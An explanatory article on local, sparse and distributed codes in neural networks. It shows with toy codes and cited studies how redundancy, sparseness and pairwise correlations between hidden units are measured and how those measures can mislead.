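# Sparse and distributed codes in neural networks: how redundancy and functional subgroups are measured

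## What are local, sparse and distributed codes, and what is redundancy?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each input produces a pattern of activity in the units of a hidden layer, which lies between the input and the output. The layer's code is the relation between inputs and these patterns. Neuroscientists also use the word "code" for the way populations of nerve cells respond to sights and sounds, and much of the vocabulary for describing codes came from neuroscience.

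Codes differ in how many units represent each thing, which may be one unit, a handful or half the layer. They also differ in redundancy, the degree to which units carry the same information. Both properties affect whether we can tell what a single unit stands for, and how much of a layer a network can lose and still work.

### Units, layers and the activation matrix

Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, describes a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, one for each small patch of the image, and 10 output units, one for each digit. Between them sit 9 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every incoming activity by a number, the weight on that connection, adds up the products and puts the total through a fixed input-output function. The result is a single number, the unit's activation:

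activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆)

The x's are the activities of the input units, the w's are the weights and f is the input-output function. During training, a program shows the network many examples with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The designer decides what the input and output units mean, but nobody chooses what the nine hidden units mean, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network with no hidden units has no internal representation, so the coding supplied by the outside world has to suffice.

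To study a hidden layer, researchers hold the weights fixed, run a set of examples through the network and record every unit's activation. These activations form a table called the activation matrix, in which each row holds the whole layer's response to one example and each column holds one unit's activations across all examples. For the digit network, a thousand images would give a matrix of 1,000 rows and 9 columns. A unit fires on an example when its activation exceeds a stated threshold.

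The choice of values in the table can affect how similar two units look. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) uses the weighted totals from before the input-output function, while *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the final activations. Many common functions turn every negative total into zero, so two units can have quite different totals but similar activations.

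### Four toy codes

A toy example is useful here because a real layer's matrix is too large to print and its code is usually not known in advance. Suppose a layer must represent eight equally likely inputs, each labelled by three binary digits (bits) from 000 to 111, and every unit is either active (1) or silent (0).

The local code (a) has a separate unit for each input. The bit code (b) has three units, each of which copies one bit of the label. The duplicate code (c) has two copies of each of those units. The parity code (d) has the same three units as the bit code, plus a fourth that is active when the label contains an odd number of 1s.

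| Input | (a) Local: A1 to A8 | (b) Bit: B1 to B3 | (c) Duplicate: C1 to C6 | (d) Parity: D1 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 011 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 100 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
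| 101 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 110 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 111 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

Each code's column of the table is a complete activation matrix. All four codes tell the eight inputs apart without error.

### Local, distributed and sparse

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the definitions that most later work follows. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

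The second half of that definition matters when a code has duplicate units. Suppose the local code (a) had two identical units for each input. Every input would then activate two units, but each unit would respond to only one input. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, still count this as local because the representations of different items do not overlap. A definition based only on the number of active units would classify it as distributed, an objection that Spratling and Johnson (2004) raise to such definitions in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*.

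The bit code (b) is distributed with respect to the inputs, because B1 is active for four of them and identifying a single input requires the states of all three units, including silent ones. The same code is local with respect to the bits, since B1 represents only the first bit. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", because it expresses a relation, in this case a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. Classifying a layer's code as local or distributed therefore requires a list of the things the layer is supposed to represent, which an activation matrix does not include.

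Sparseness is a separate property that depends on the fraction of units each example activates. This fraction is small in a sparse code and around half in a dense code. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, gives the computer keyboard, with one key per character, as an example of a local code and ASCII, the binary code for characters, as an example of a dense one. Some neuroscientists, including Rolls and Tovee (1995), list local, fully distributed and sparse codes as three alternatives, which makes "sparse" and "distributed" sound mutually exclusive.

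A code can be both sparse and distributed. In a layer of 100 units where exactly five are active for each item, the code is sparse because only 5% of the layer is active at a time. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five units out of 100, and each unit belongs to 3,764,376 of those combinations. If the layer used even a few thousand of them, chosen at random, each unit would help represent many items, so the code would also be distributed. Among the toy codes, the local code (a) has one unit in eight active, and the other three have half their units active on average.

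A trained network's code may be neither purely local nor fully distributed. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared separately trained vision networks and found a mix of local codes and codes spread "slightly, but not fully" over several units.

### Reasons for each kind of code

Földiák rated the three kinds of code on seven properties. The ratings rest mostly on theory.

| Property | Local | Sparse | Dense |
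|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items the units can represent | very low | high | very high |
| Number of associations a memory can store | limited | high | low |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of faults | none | high | very high |
| Items represented at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

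With N on-off units, a local code can represent N items and a dense code 2^N. With 100 units, a local code can therefore represent 100 items, a code with exactly five active units 75 million, and a dense code about 10³⁰. Földiák considers most of the dense code's capacity superfluous because no animal will ever encounter that many patterns.

A more compact code can be harder for later units to read. Suppose a later unit, which adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold, has to respond to labels with an odd number of 1s. With the local code (a), it only needs to add A2, A3, A5 and A8. With the bit code (b), it cannot respond correctly without another layer, because no choice of three weights and a threshold separates these labels from the rest. With the parity code (d), it only needs to read D4.

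Generalisation was the main attraction of distributed codes for the connectionists, the researchers who in the 1980s modelled thought with networks of simple units. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of the units active for chimpanzees. Many of these units are also active for gorillas, so the same change affects what the network predicts about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections restrict the effect to units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. This requires the layer to contain two subgroups of units, one with the same pattern for every ape and one with a different pattern for each. A local code has no such overlap, so it needs an extra mechanism to generalise from one ape to another. The drawback of overlap is that unrelated items can interfere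 with each other.

The same chapter also argues for broadly tuned units. Each of n units responds whenever a feature falls inside a zone of radius r, in a space of k dimensions such as position, orientation and size. The pattern of active units changes every time the feature crosses the edge of a zone, and there are more edges to cross when the zones are larger. Accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate with the same number of units. This "coarse coding" breaks down when several features fall within one zone, or when neighbouring features require very different responses.

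Tolerance of damage is a reason to use a distributed code only if the code has spare units. Hinton describes experiments in which David Sparks and his co-workers studied how a monkey's brain directs its eyes. Many cells each represent a slightly different movement, and the eye makes the average of them. When the experimenters anaesthetised some cells, the eye moved to the average of the rest. The bit code (b) is also distributed, but it is dense and has no spare units, so losing B1 makes 000 and 100 indistinguishable. Földiák uses duplication to illustrate how spare units protect a code. If one unit works 99% of the time and failures are independent, at least one of a pair works 99.99% of the time. The duplicate code (c) has this protection but needs three more units.

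Distributed codes also allow a division of labour. Hinton and colleagues expected the brain to use separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed codes inside each module. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Barlow and the reduction of redundancy

The term "redundancy" came into this subject from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, where it means the fraction of a channel's capacity that goes unused. It equals 1 − H/C, where H is the average information in a message and C is the most the channel could carry in the same time. For eight equally likely inputs and n on-off units, H is 3 bits and C is n bits, so the redundancy is 1 − 3/n. This is zero for the bit code (b), a quarter for the parity code (d), a half for the duplicate code (c) and five-eighths for the local code (a).

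The psychologist Fred Attneave proposed in 1954 that perception exploits the redundancy in sensory input. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) applied this idea to nerve cells. He hypothesized that relays in the sensory pathways recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He also treated the average firing rate as a limit on capacity. If the units of the local code (a) may fire only one time in eight, their joint capacity drops from 8 bits to about 4.3, and the redundancy drops from 63% to 31%.

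For example, such recoding could take place in a relay with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Usually both inputs are silent, and B almost never fires without A. To save impulses, the relay represents the most common input (neither fires) by silence in both outputs, and the rarest (B alone) by firing in both. Whichever way it assigns the remaining two cases, one output fibre fires exactly when A and B differ. Studying that fibre's response to only one of the inputs would not reveal this. D4 in the parity code (d) has a similar function for three bits.

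Forty years later Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew part of the idea. The two human optic nerves have about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. Capacity therefore grows along the pathway, but the amount of information cannot, so redundancy must rise. He also thought that tightly compressed codes are bad for learning, because a brain judging how often an input occurs benefits from an element that is active only for that input. In the simpler of two models he cites, counting R inputs reliably takes about R elements, whereas telling them apart takes only log₂R. For eight inputs, that means eight units for counting and three for telling them apart, the sizes of the local code (a) and the bit code (b). Barlow now argued that the brain should make redundancy explicit instead of removing it, and he conceded that using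 one word for so many forms of redundancy "may be a little misleading".

### Three senses of redundancy

Work on neural networks uses the word in at least three senses, and they can disagree about the same layer.

Two units can be redundant because they have **similar responses**, meaning that their columns in the activation matrix nearly match. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes redundant neurons as having similar weights and activations. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* uses a training method that penalises units that fire similarly across a batch of examples, and cites Barlow's tradition as the reason. Among the toy codes, only the duplicate code (c) has such pairs.

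Redundancy can mean **shared information about a target**, where the target is whatever one wants to read from the layer, such as which digit an image shows. Two units are redundant about the target to the extent that each supplies the same information. Their responses can still differ, since a unit that is active exactly when another is silent carries the same information. In a classifier of handwritten digits, *Shannon observables* (2025) found that this kind of redundancy generally rose over training. Synergy is the opposite case, in which information is available only from several units read together. In the bit code (b), one or two units give no information about whether the label has an odd number of 1s, but all three together determine it. Usage of these terms varies. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) labels two components "synergistic" when their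 activations have a strong positive correlation, which would suggest redundancy as defined here.

Neurons can come to share more information without becoming more correlated on average. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) estimated how much information about the stimulus a group of neurons would carry if their correlations were absent, then subtracted the information the group actually carried. This difference grew as the macaques learned the task. Average noise correlation, the variation that neurons share when the stimulus stays the same, showed no systematic change, so measuring it alone would have missed the effect.

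**Replaceability.** A unit is redundant in this sense if the network performs as well without it. The parity code (d) can lose any one of its four units, because the other three determine the missing value. Yet no two of its units respond alike; each pair agrees on four of the eight inputs, as expected by chance. For real networks, *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) cites dropout, a training method that silences a random share of the units at each step, as evidence of considerable redundancy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dropout pushes a network to store information in several places, and a layer trained without it may have fewer redundant units.

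Similar responses among units do not guarantee every kind of robustness. *Training Deep Spiking Auto-encoders without Bursting or Dying Neurons through Regularization* (2021) studied networks that learn to reproduce their input using discrete pulses. Some had groups of strongly correlated units, a sign of redundancy, but this did not seem to help against noise in the images. Redundancy can help when one unit breaks because its copies still work, but noise in an image reaches all the copies at once.

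### From weak correlations to a claim about the code

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two columns of the matrix rise and fall together. It is by far the easiest of these measurements to make, because it requires no target and no removal of units. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* treats correlations near zero as a sign of diverse units and high ones as a sign of coordination or redundancy. *FlowGenesis* (2026) sorts units into at most five groups by their correlations on half of the examples and uses the other half to check the result. In a network trained on small pictures of clothing, it found three prominent groups of strongly correlated units, with weaker or negative correlations between groups. In deep spiking networks, *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) found weak but statistically significant pairwise correlations,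 along with groups of units whose joint firing predicted the firing of a unit in the next layer.

Findings like these make it easy to generalize that a layer whose units correlate only weakly across examples uses a distributed code with weak redundancy. This generalization relies on a single comparison of columns for conclusions about both how the units represent things and how much they repeat one another, and it does not specify which sense of redundancy is weak.

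## How sparse is a learned code, and how is that measured?

Researchers measure sparseness separately from correlations between units, because correlations do not show how many units are active at once. Population sparseness is measured across a row of the activation matrix, which holds every unit's response to one example, and is high when few units respond. Lifetime sparseness is measured down a column, which holds one unit's responses to all the examples, and is high when the unit responds to few of them.

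### Formulas for sparseness

The simplest measure of sparsity is the fraction of activations above a threshold. It is 1/8 for the local code (a) and averages 1/2 for the other three toy codes. In those three, the fraction ranges from 0 in the row for 000 to 1 in the row for 111.

This count ignores how strongly the units fire. The Treves-Rolls ratio, which bears the names of the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, takes strength into account. For activations r₁ to rₙ it is the squared mean divided by the mean square:

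a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

If k of n on-off units are active, a is k/n. If four units have activations of 8, 1, 1 and 0, three quarters of them are active, but a is 6.25/16.5, or 0.38, because one unit dominates. A sparser row has a lower a, so some researchers reverse the scale. *Correlated activity supports efficient cortical processing* (Hung, Cui and colleagues, 2015) uses S = (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), which is 0 when all activations are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. For the four units, S is 0.83.

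Hoyer's index compares the sum of the absolute activations (L1) with the square root of the sum of their squares (L2):

Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Hoyer's index also runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0.77 for the four units. When no activation is negative, L1/L2 equals √(na), so Hoyer's index and the Treves-Rolls ratio rank the rows of a layer in the same order of sparseness.

Scores from layers of different sizes are harder to compare. The bit code (b) has an average Hoyer score of 0.66 over its eight inputs and the duplicate code (c) averages 0.51, although both have half their units active on average. These averages follow the convention in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, which gives a row with no activity a score of 1.

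Population size affects kurtosis even more. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) uses kurtosis to measure population sparseness. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and above 0 when a few neurons respond far more than the rest. It averaged 2.24 for striped patterns in recordings of 66 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, but −0.72 in populations of 10 neurons combined from different recording sessions. The difference disappeared when the larger population was reduced to 10 neurons, so it came from the number of neurons and not from how they were recorded.

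### Sparse rows with the same units active every time

The two kinds of sparseness can disagree. Here are three layers of four on-off units, each responding to four examples:

| Example | Constant layer | Burst layer | Local layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

A quarter of the entries are active in each of the three layers. The average fraction active is the same over rows (examples) as over columns (units) because both averages count the same cells, so a single percentage for a whole layer cannot distinguish the three. In the constant layer, only one unit is active on each example, but it is the same unit every time. In the burst layer, each unit is active on only one example in four, but all the units are active on that same example. The local layer is the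 only one in which each example activates few units and each unit is active on few examples.

Lehky and colleagues called the effect in the constant layer "pseudosparseness". Their index of it is the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli, which are the rows of the matrix. In a model of 100 neurons, they drew responses from one distribution and assigned them to neurons, first in a new arrangement for every stimulus and then in the same arrangement for all stimuli. Kurtosis was 1.705 both times, while the index rose from 0 to 1.

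Across 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. The highest value came from recordings in the lateral intraparietal area, in which the animals saw only eight simple shapes, but the index was also about 0.72 in V1 with hundreds of stimuli. In one monkey, the V1 neurons that responded most to striped patterns also tended to respond most to natural images, with a correlation of 0.987 between their average responses to the two.

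Modeling suggested that this happens because neurons differ in how much they fire without any stimulus. This limits what can be concluded from the index, because a neuron with a high resting rate makes all the rows look alike but may still carry information in small changes around that rate. Still, the result undermines the usual interpretation of a high population score, that each stimulus activates its own small set of neurons.

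The generalization that units are weakly correlated compares columns (each unit's activity across inputs), not rows (all units' activity for one input). Suppose every unit has its own steady level of activity and varies slightly around it, independently of the others. The columns are then uncorrelated, but the rows are nearly identical. Weak correlations between units can therefore occur in a layer where the same few units produce most of the activity for every input.

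### Thresholds, outliers, dead units and small test sets

Counting active units is easy with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns every negative input into exactly zero. Many recent language models use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, whose output is often close to zero but rarely equal to it. The fraction of units counted as active then depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

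One way round this is to change the network. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, replaced GELU with ReLU in an image classifier so that they could count zeros, and accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Another way is to measure how much of its activity the network needs. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the largest activations in each row, up to a chosen share of the total absolute activity, and set the rest to zero. They call the highest fraction of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy the "critical sparsity". This measure is useful, but it is closer to a measure of how much weak activity the network can do without than to a count of inactive units.

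A single huge activation can make a dense row of activations look sparse. If 99 of 100 units have an activation of 1 and the last has an activation of 1,000, all of them are active, yet the Treves-Rolls ratio is 0.012, close to the 0.01 that one active unit in a hundred would give. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such outliers explain some oddly high sparsity readings in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, where rounding may have turned the smallest activations into zeros.

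Dead units, which never fire, add zeros to the activations for every example. If half of a layer's units are dead and each of the others fires on half of the examples, 75% of the activations are zero, even though the working units use a dense code.

A unit can also look dead because nothing in the test set triggers it. The best-known case comes from recordings that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published in 2005 of human brain cells that seemed to respond to a single person. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin calculated how often such recordings would miss a cell. A cell that responds to a fraction α of all images stays silent through p images with probability (1 − α)^p. Each session used about 94 images, so a cell that responds to 4% of images would go unnoticed only 2% of the time, but one that responds to 0.023% would go unnoticed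 98% of the time.

Those two percentages come from fitting the data with two populations of cells. The fit has three unknowns and uses three measured numbers, so its success is weak evidence for the model. Stronger evidence is that 51 cells responded to exactly one image, when the 4% population alone should have produced about 8. Collins and Jin also estimate that the electrodes had roughly 30 times as many cells within range as they detected. If so, an average over only the detected cells would make the tissue look much more active than it is.

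In an artificial network every unit can be recorded, so only the first problem remains, but it can still be serious. A unit that fires on one example in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never firing on a test set of 10,000 examples, and so appearing dead.

### Local codes in small networks

Small networks avoid the problem because researchers can test them on every pattern in the task. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500-bit strings into ten classes. Strings in the same class shared a block of bits and were otherwise random. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations for one class were all above, or all below, its activations for all other strings, with a gap of more than 0.05.

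Such units usually made up 0–10% of the hidden layer. They were more common when there were fewer examples per class and when the random part of the input contained few 1s, so that the shared block stood out. Switching off bits of the shared block at random made these units rarer, and none were left once about 40% of the block was missing. They also became rare when the output layer had one unit per class, as is normal in a classifier. This was the opposite of what Gale and colleagues had expected. They had used outputs spread over 50 bits because they thought local outputs would encourage local codes in the hidden layer.

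High dropout rates greatly increased the number of local codes. The average was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. With only ten classes, 74 local codes means that many units represented the same class. These networks apparently compensated for unreliable units by duplicating local codes, which is redundancy in the sense that units respond similarly.

The survey also shows why a sparseness score cannot identify a local code. Some of the selective units were "selectively off", meaning they were active for nine classes and quiet for the tenth. Such a unit is local with respect to the tenth class, but its lifetime sparseness is very low.

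### Sparseness in transformers

Most measurements of sparseness concern the wide hidden layers in the feed-forward blocks of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each row of the matrix is the layer's response to one token, a word or piece of a word.

Li and colleagues found that about half the activations were nonzero before training, as expected from random weights and ReLU. After training, 3.0% were nonzero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image classifier. The layers measured in both models have 3,072 units each, so 3.0% is about 92 active units per token. Wider layers had a lower percentage of active units but more of them in total.

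The same study also checked the columns, which rules out the constant layer as an explanation. In the first layer of a trained T5 model, 93.5% of the units fired on less than 10% of 409,600 tokens. A few fired about half the time, and none were dead. The other layers looked similar. This is good evidence that the layers are sparse in both senses, but it does not measure how much the sets of active units overlap from one token to the next.

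Sparseness on its own is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about the structure of its task, let alone that each unit has found a rare and meaningful feature. Li and colleagues also trained image classifiers on random labels, and every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units active. They suspect that the sparseness comes from the training process, which tends to push activations down from the start.

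Measured sparsity varies widely across more recent language models. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU, which also produces exact zeros. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 99% zeros, with a negligible loss of performance, in models trained with ReLU and a small penalty on the total activation.

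| Model | What the percentage counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | exact zeros | 97.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | exact zeros | about 82% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | exact zeros | 92.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| ReLU models with a penalty | exact zeros | over 99% | Cetin and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | critical sparsity | 51.9% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
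| Gemma 3, 1 billion | critical sparsity | 50.2% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | critical sparsity | 74.1% | Szatkowski and colleagues |

The last three rows show how many activations could be removed without much harm to the model. They aren't directly comparable with the other rows, because a ReLU model might also work without many of its nonzero activations. Comparisons within each scale are more reliable. Critical sparsity generally rose with model size and was higher still, at 84.1%, in the instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma 3. It also varied considerably between tasks, so a model's figure depends on the test set.

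The number of active units varies widely between tokens, which an average doesn't show. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, the most active token often had orders of magnitude more active units than the average one. In mixture-of-experts models, measured sparsity also depends on which units are counted. These models divide the feed-forward layer into separate blocks and send each token to a few of them, 8 out of 128 in the Qwen3 model that Szatkowski and colleagues examined. If units in the idle blocks count as silent, about 94% of the layer is silent even when every unit in the chosen blocks is active.

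All these figures describe single units. A layer that is dense by this measure may still contain sparse features if each feature corresponds to a direction across many units.

### Sparseness in networks that generalize late

Some networks fit their training examples early but do well on new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. If the delay ends when the network reorganizes its hidden layer, sparseness might be a sign of the change. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* tests this idea with a set of indicators for networks with 1,000 hidden units, switching seven mechanisms on and off. Two mechanisms had most of the effect. "Homeostasis" raises a unit's threshold if the unit fires on more than 12% of examples and lowers it if the unit fires on fewer, and "structural plasticity" keeps only the strongest connections.

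In the first task, the input is a list of 40 signs and the label is the product of the first three. Without any of the mechanisms, the network reached perfect accuracy on its training set after 70 passes through the data and on new examples after 137. With all of them, it took 16 and 18 passes, respectively. On average, 88% of activations were silent in the 15 fastest configurations, compared with 58% in the 15 slowest.

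The fastest configuration shows how much the choice of measure matters. In that network, 86% of activations were silent, but 83% of the units were dead, so the surviving units must have fired on about 82% of examples. Two examples with different labels shared, on average, 93% of the units that were active for either. This looks much more like pseudosparseness than a code that uses a different set of units for each input. About 137 units were active on a typical example, but the seven with the largest incoming weights were enough to reproduce the network's decisions. The average Hoyer score, 0.999, would suggest that a single unit dominated each row.

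In the second task the examples form four clusters, two for each label, in a space of 40,000 dimensions, and 5% of the training labels are wrong. These four configurations show how differently the hidden layer can turn out:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis | off | on | off | on |
| Connections kept | all | all | 35% | 35% |
| Training step at 90% test accuracy | never | 1,694 | 3,975 | 1,427 |
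| Silent activations | 20% | 82% | 26% | 86% |
| Hoyer index, rows | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Hoyer index, columns | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Specialization | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Separation of clusters | 2.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| Effective rank | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Mean absolute correlation | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Specialization is 0 for a unit that is equally active for all four clusters and 1 for a unit active for only one. Separation compares the squared distances between cluster centres with the spread within clusters. Effective rank is the number of dimensions the activity occupies, as a share of the maximum. The configurations also differ in some minor mechanisms.

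The study concludes that no single pattern is associated with success on this task. The results from A and B alone would suggest that sparseness is linked to generalization, but C also learned the rule, with three quarters of its activations nonzero, and D learned it with poorly separated clusters and activity spread over many dimensions.

There are two more reasons for caution. The indicators come from networks that had finished training, so they compare configurations and do not track how one network changes during its late improvement. Homeostasis also aims at 12% activity by design, so the mostly silent activations in networks that use it cannot be attributed to learning the rule.

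### Sparse units and correlated units

In the table above, the sparser layers also have weaker correlations. This fits a common assumption in neuroscience that there is little redundancy between the neurons in a sparse code. Hung and colleagues tested this assumption in macaques.

They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects, using arrays of 64 sites spaced 0.2 mm apart. Five insertions in four lightly anaesthetized animals gave 250 usable sites. For each site they calculated the sparseness S from its average responses to a set of pictures, so S measures lifetime sparseness. They also calculated the average correlation between the site's responses and those of every other site in the same array.

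A site's sparseness was almost unrelated to how strongly it correlated with its neighbours (r = −0.09), explaining less than 1% of the variation. Unreliable measurement is probably not the reason, because both measures were fairly stable across the two sets of pictures (r = 0.72 and 0.70). However, a site often pooled signals from several neurons, and single neurons might show a closer link.

Most sites correlated only weakly with the rest, but a small minority correlated more strongly, and a low average correlation across the array would not have revealed them. In earlier work on the same recordings, the group found that four or five of these correlated sites were enough to recognize the category of a new object as well as the entire array could.

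## What does correlated firing across examples tell us?

A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and most studies summarize the correlations between pairs as a histogram or a single number. How to interpret the result depends on the examples, the choice of summary and what makes the units vary.

### From activations to a summary

The measurement starts from the activation matrix for a chosen set of examples. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025), for instance, uses the whole training set and, in image networks, treats each channel (one filter applied at every position in the image) as a single unit.

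The next step is to centre each column by subtracting the unit's average activation. The Pearson correlation between units u and v is then

r = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the activations on example i, ū and v̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all the examples. The top of the fraction is positive if the two units tend to rise above their averages on the same examples, and the bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. Repeating this for every pair gives the correlation matrix, which has a row and a column for each unit.

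The correlation between two units depends on whether it is measured before or after the activation function. If one unit's total input is always the negative of the other's, the inputs correlate at −1. If those inputs are normally distributed around zero and pass through a ReLU, the outputs correlate at only −0.47, because each unit outputs zero for half of the examples.

Three common summaries of pairwise correlations are a histogram of their absolute values, the mean absolute value, and the mean square. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* plots the absolute values in a 100-bin histogram. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* reports the mean absolute correlation and uses the mean square as a training penalty. Squaring gives strong correlations more weight. A pair at 0.5 adds as much to the mean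 square as 25 pairs at 0.1, but only as much to the mean absolute value as five such pairs.

Averaging signed correlations is misleading because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose three units copy the same bit and a fourth is active exactly when that bit is 0. Three of the six pairs correlate at 1 and the other three at −1, so the average is 0, even though all four units carry the same bit. The mean absolute correlation and the mean squared correlation are both 1.

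Even the mean absolute correlation can hide redundancy. If a layer of 1,000 units consists of 500 identical pairs that are otherwise uncorrelated, its mean absolute correlation is only 0.001, although half of the units are redundant. On a histogram of the correlations, the identical pairs would form a barely visible bar at 1. A list of each unit's strongest partners, which *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps for every component, would reveal them. Researchers also cluster the whole correlation matrix to look for functional subgroups.

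A lower average correlation also doesn't necessarily change how well a network learns. In the study of late generalization, one set of networks learned the product of three signs with every mechanism except homeostasis. Their mean absolute correlation was 0.12 with the penalty on correlations and 0.26 without it, but both versions needed 35 passes through the data to reach perfect accuracy on new examples. The penalty also raised the share of dead units from 27% to 47%. Dead units add nothing to the penalty, so training can reduce the penalty by silencing units as well as by making them more diverse.

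Correlations can also fail to reflect specialization. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five arithmetic tasks. A mild penalty on the weights produced more correlations near zero, most clearly in the first layer. Stronger penalties shifted more pairs of units in the deeper layers to intermediate correlations, yet the weights became most specialized for single tasks in the deepest layer.

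### Correlations in the toy codes

The toy codes show what the matrix looks like when the code is known. Each correlation covers all eight inputs.

| Code | Pairs | Correlations | Mean absolute | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Local | 28 | −1/7 for every pair | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| (b) Bit | 3 | 0 for every pair | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Duplicate | 15 | 1 for three pairs, 0 for twelve | 0.20 | 0.20 |
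| (d) Parity | 6 | 0 for every pair | 0 | 0 |

In the local code (a), each unit has an average activation of 1/8 and no two units are ever active together. The average product of two units' deviations is 0 − 1/64 and each unit's variance is 7/64, so their correlation is −1/7. With n inputs and n units, the correlation is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.001 for 1,000 units, so the units of a large local code are almost uncorrelated. This undermines half of the generalization that weakly correlated units use a distributed code with weak redundancy, because the code here is not distributed.

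The parity code (d) shows that uncorrelated units can still be redundant. Any one of its four units is replaceable, yet every pair has a correlation of 0, and any three units are independent. The dependence appears only when all four are read together, because the number of active units is always even. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* labels two components "independent" when their correlation falls between two thresholds. That label would be correct for every pair in the parity code, even though the layer's four units are not independent as a group.

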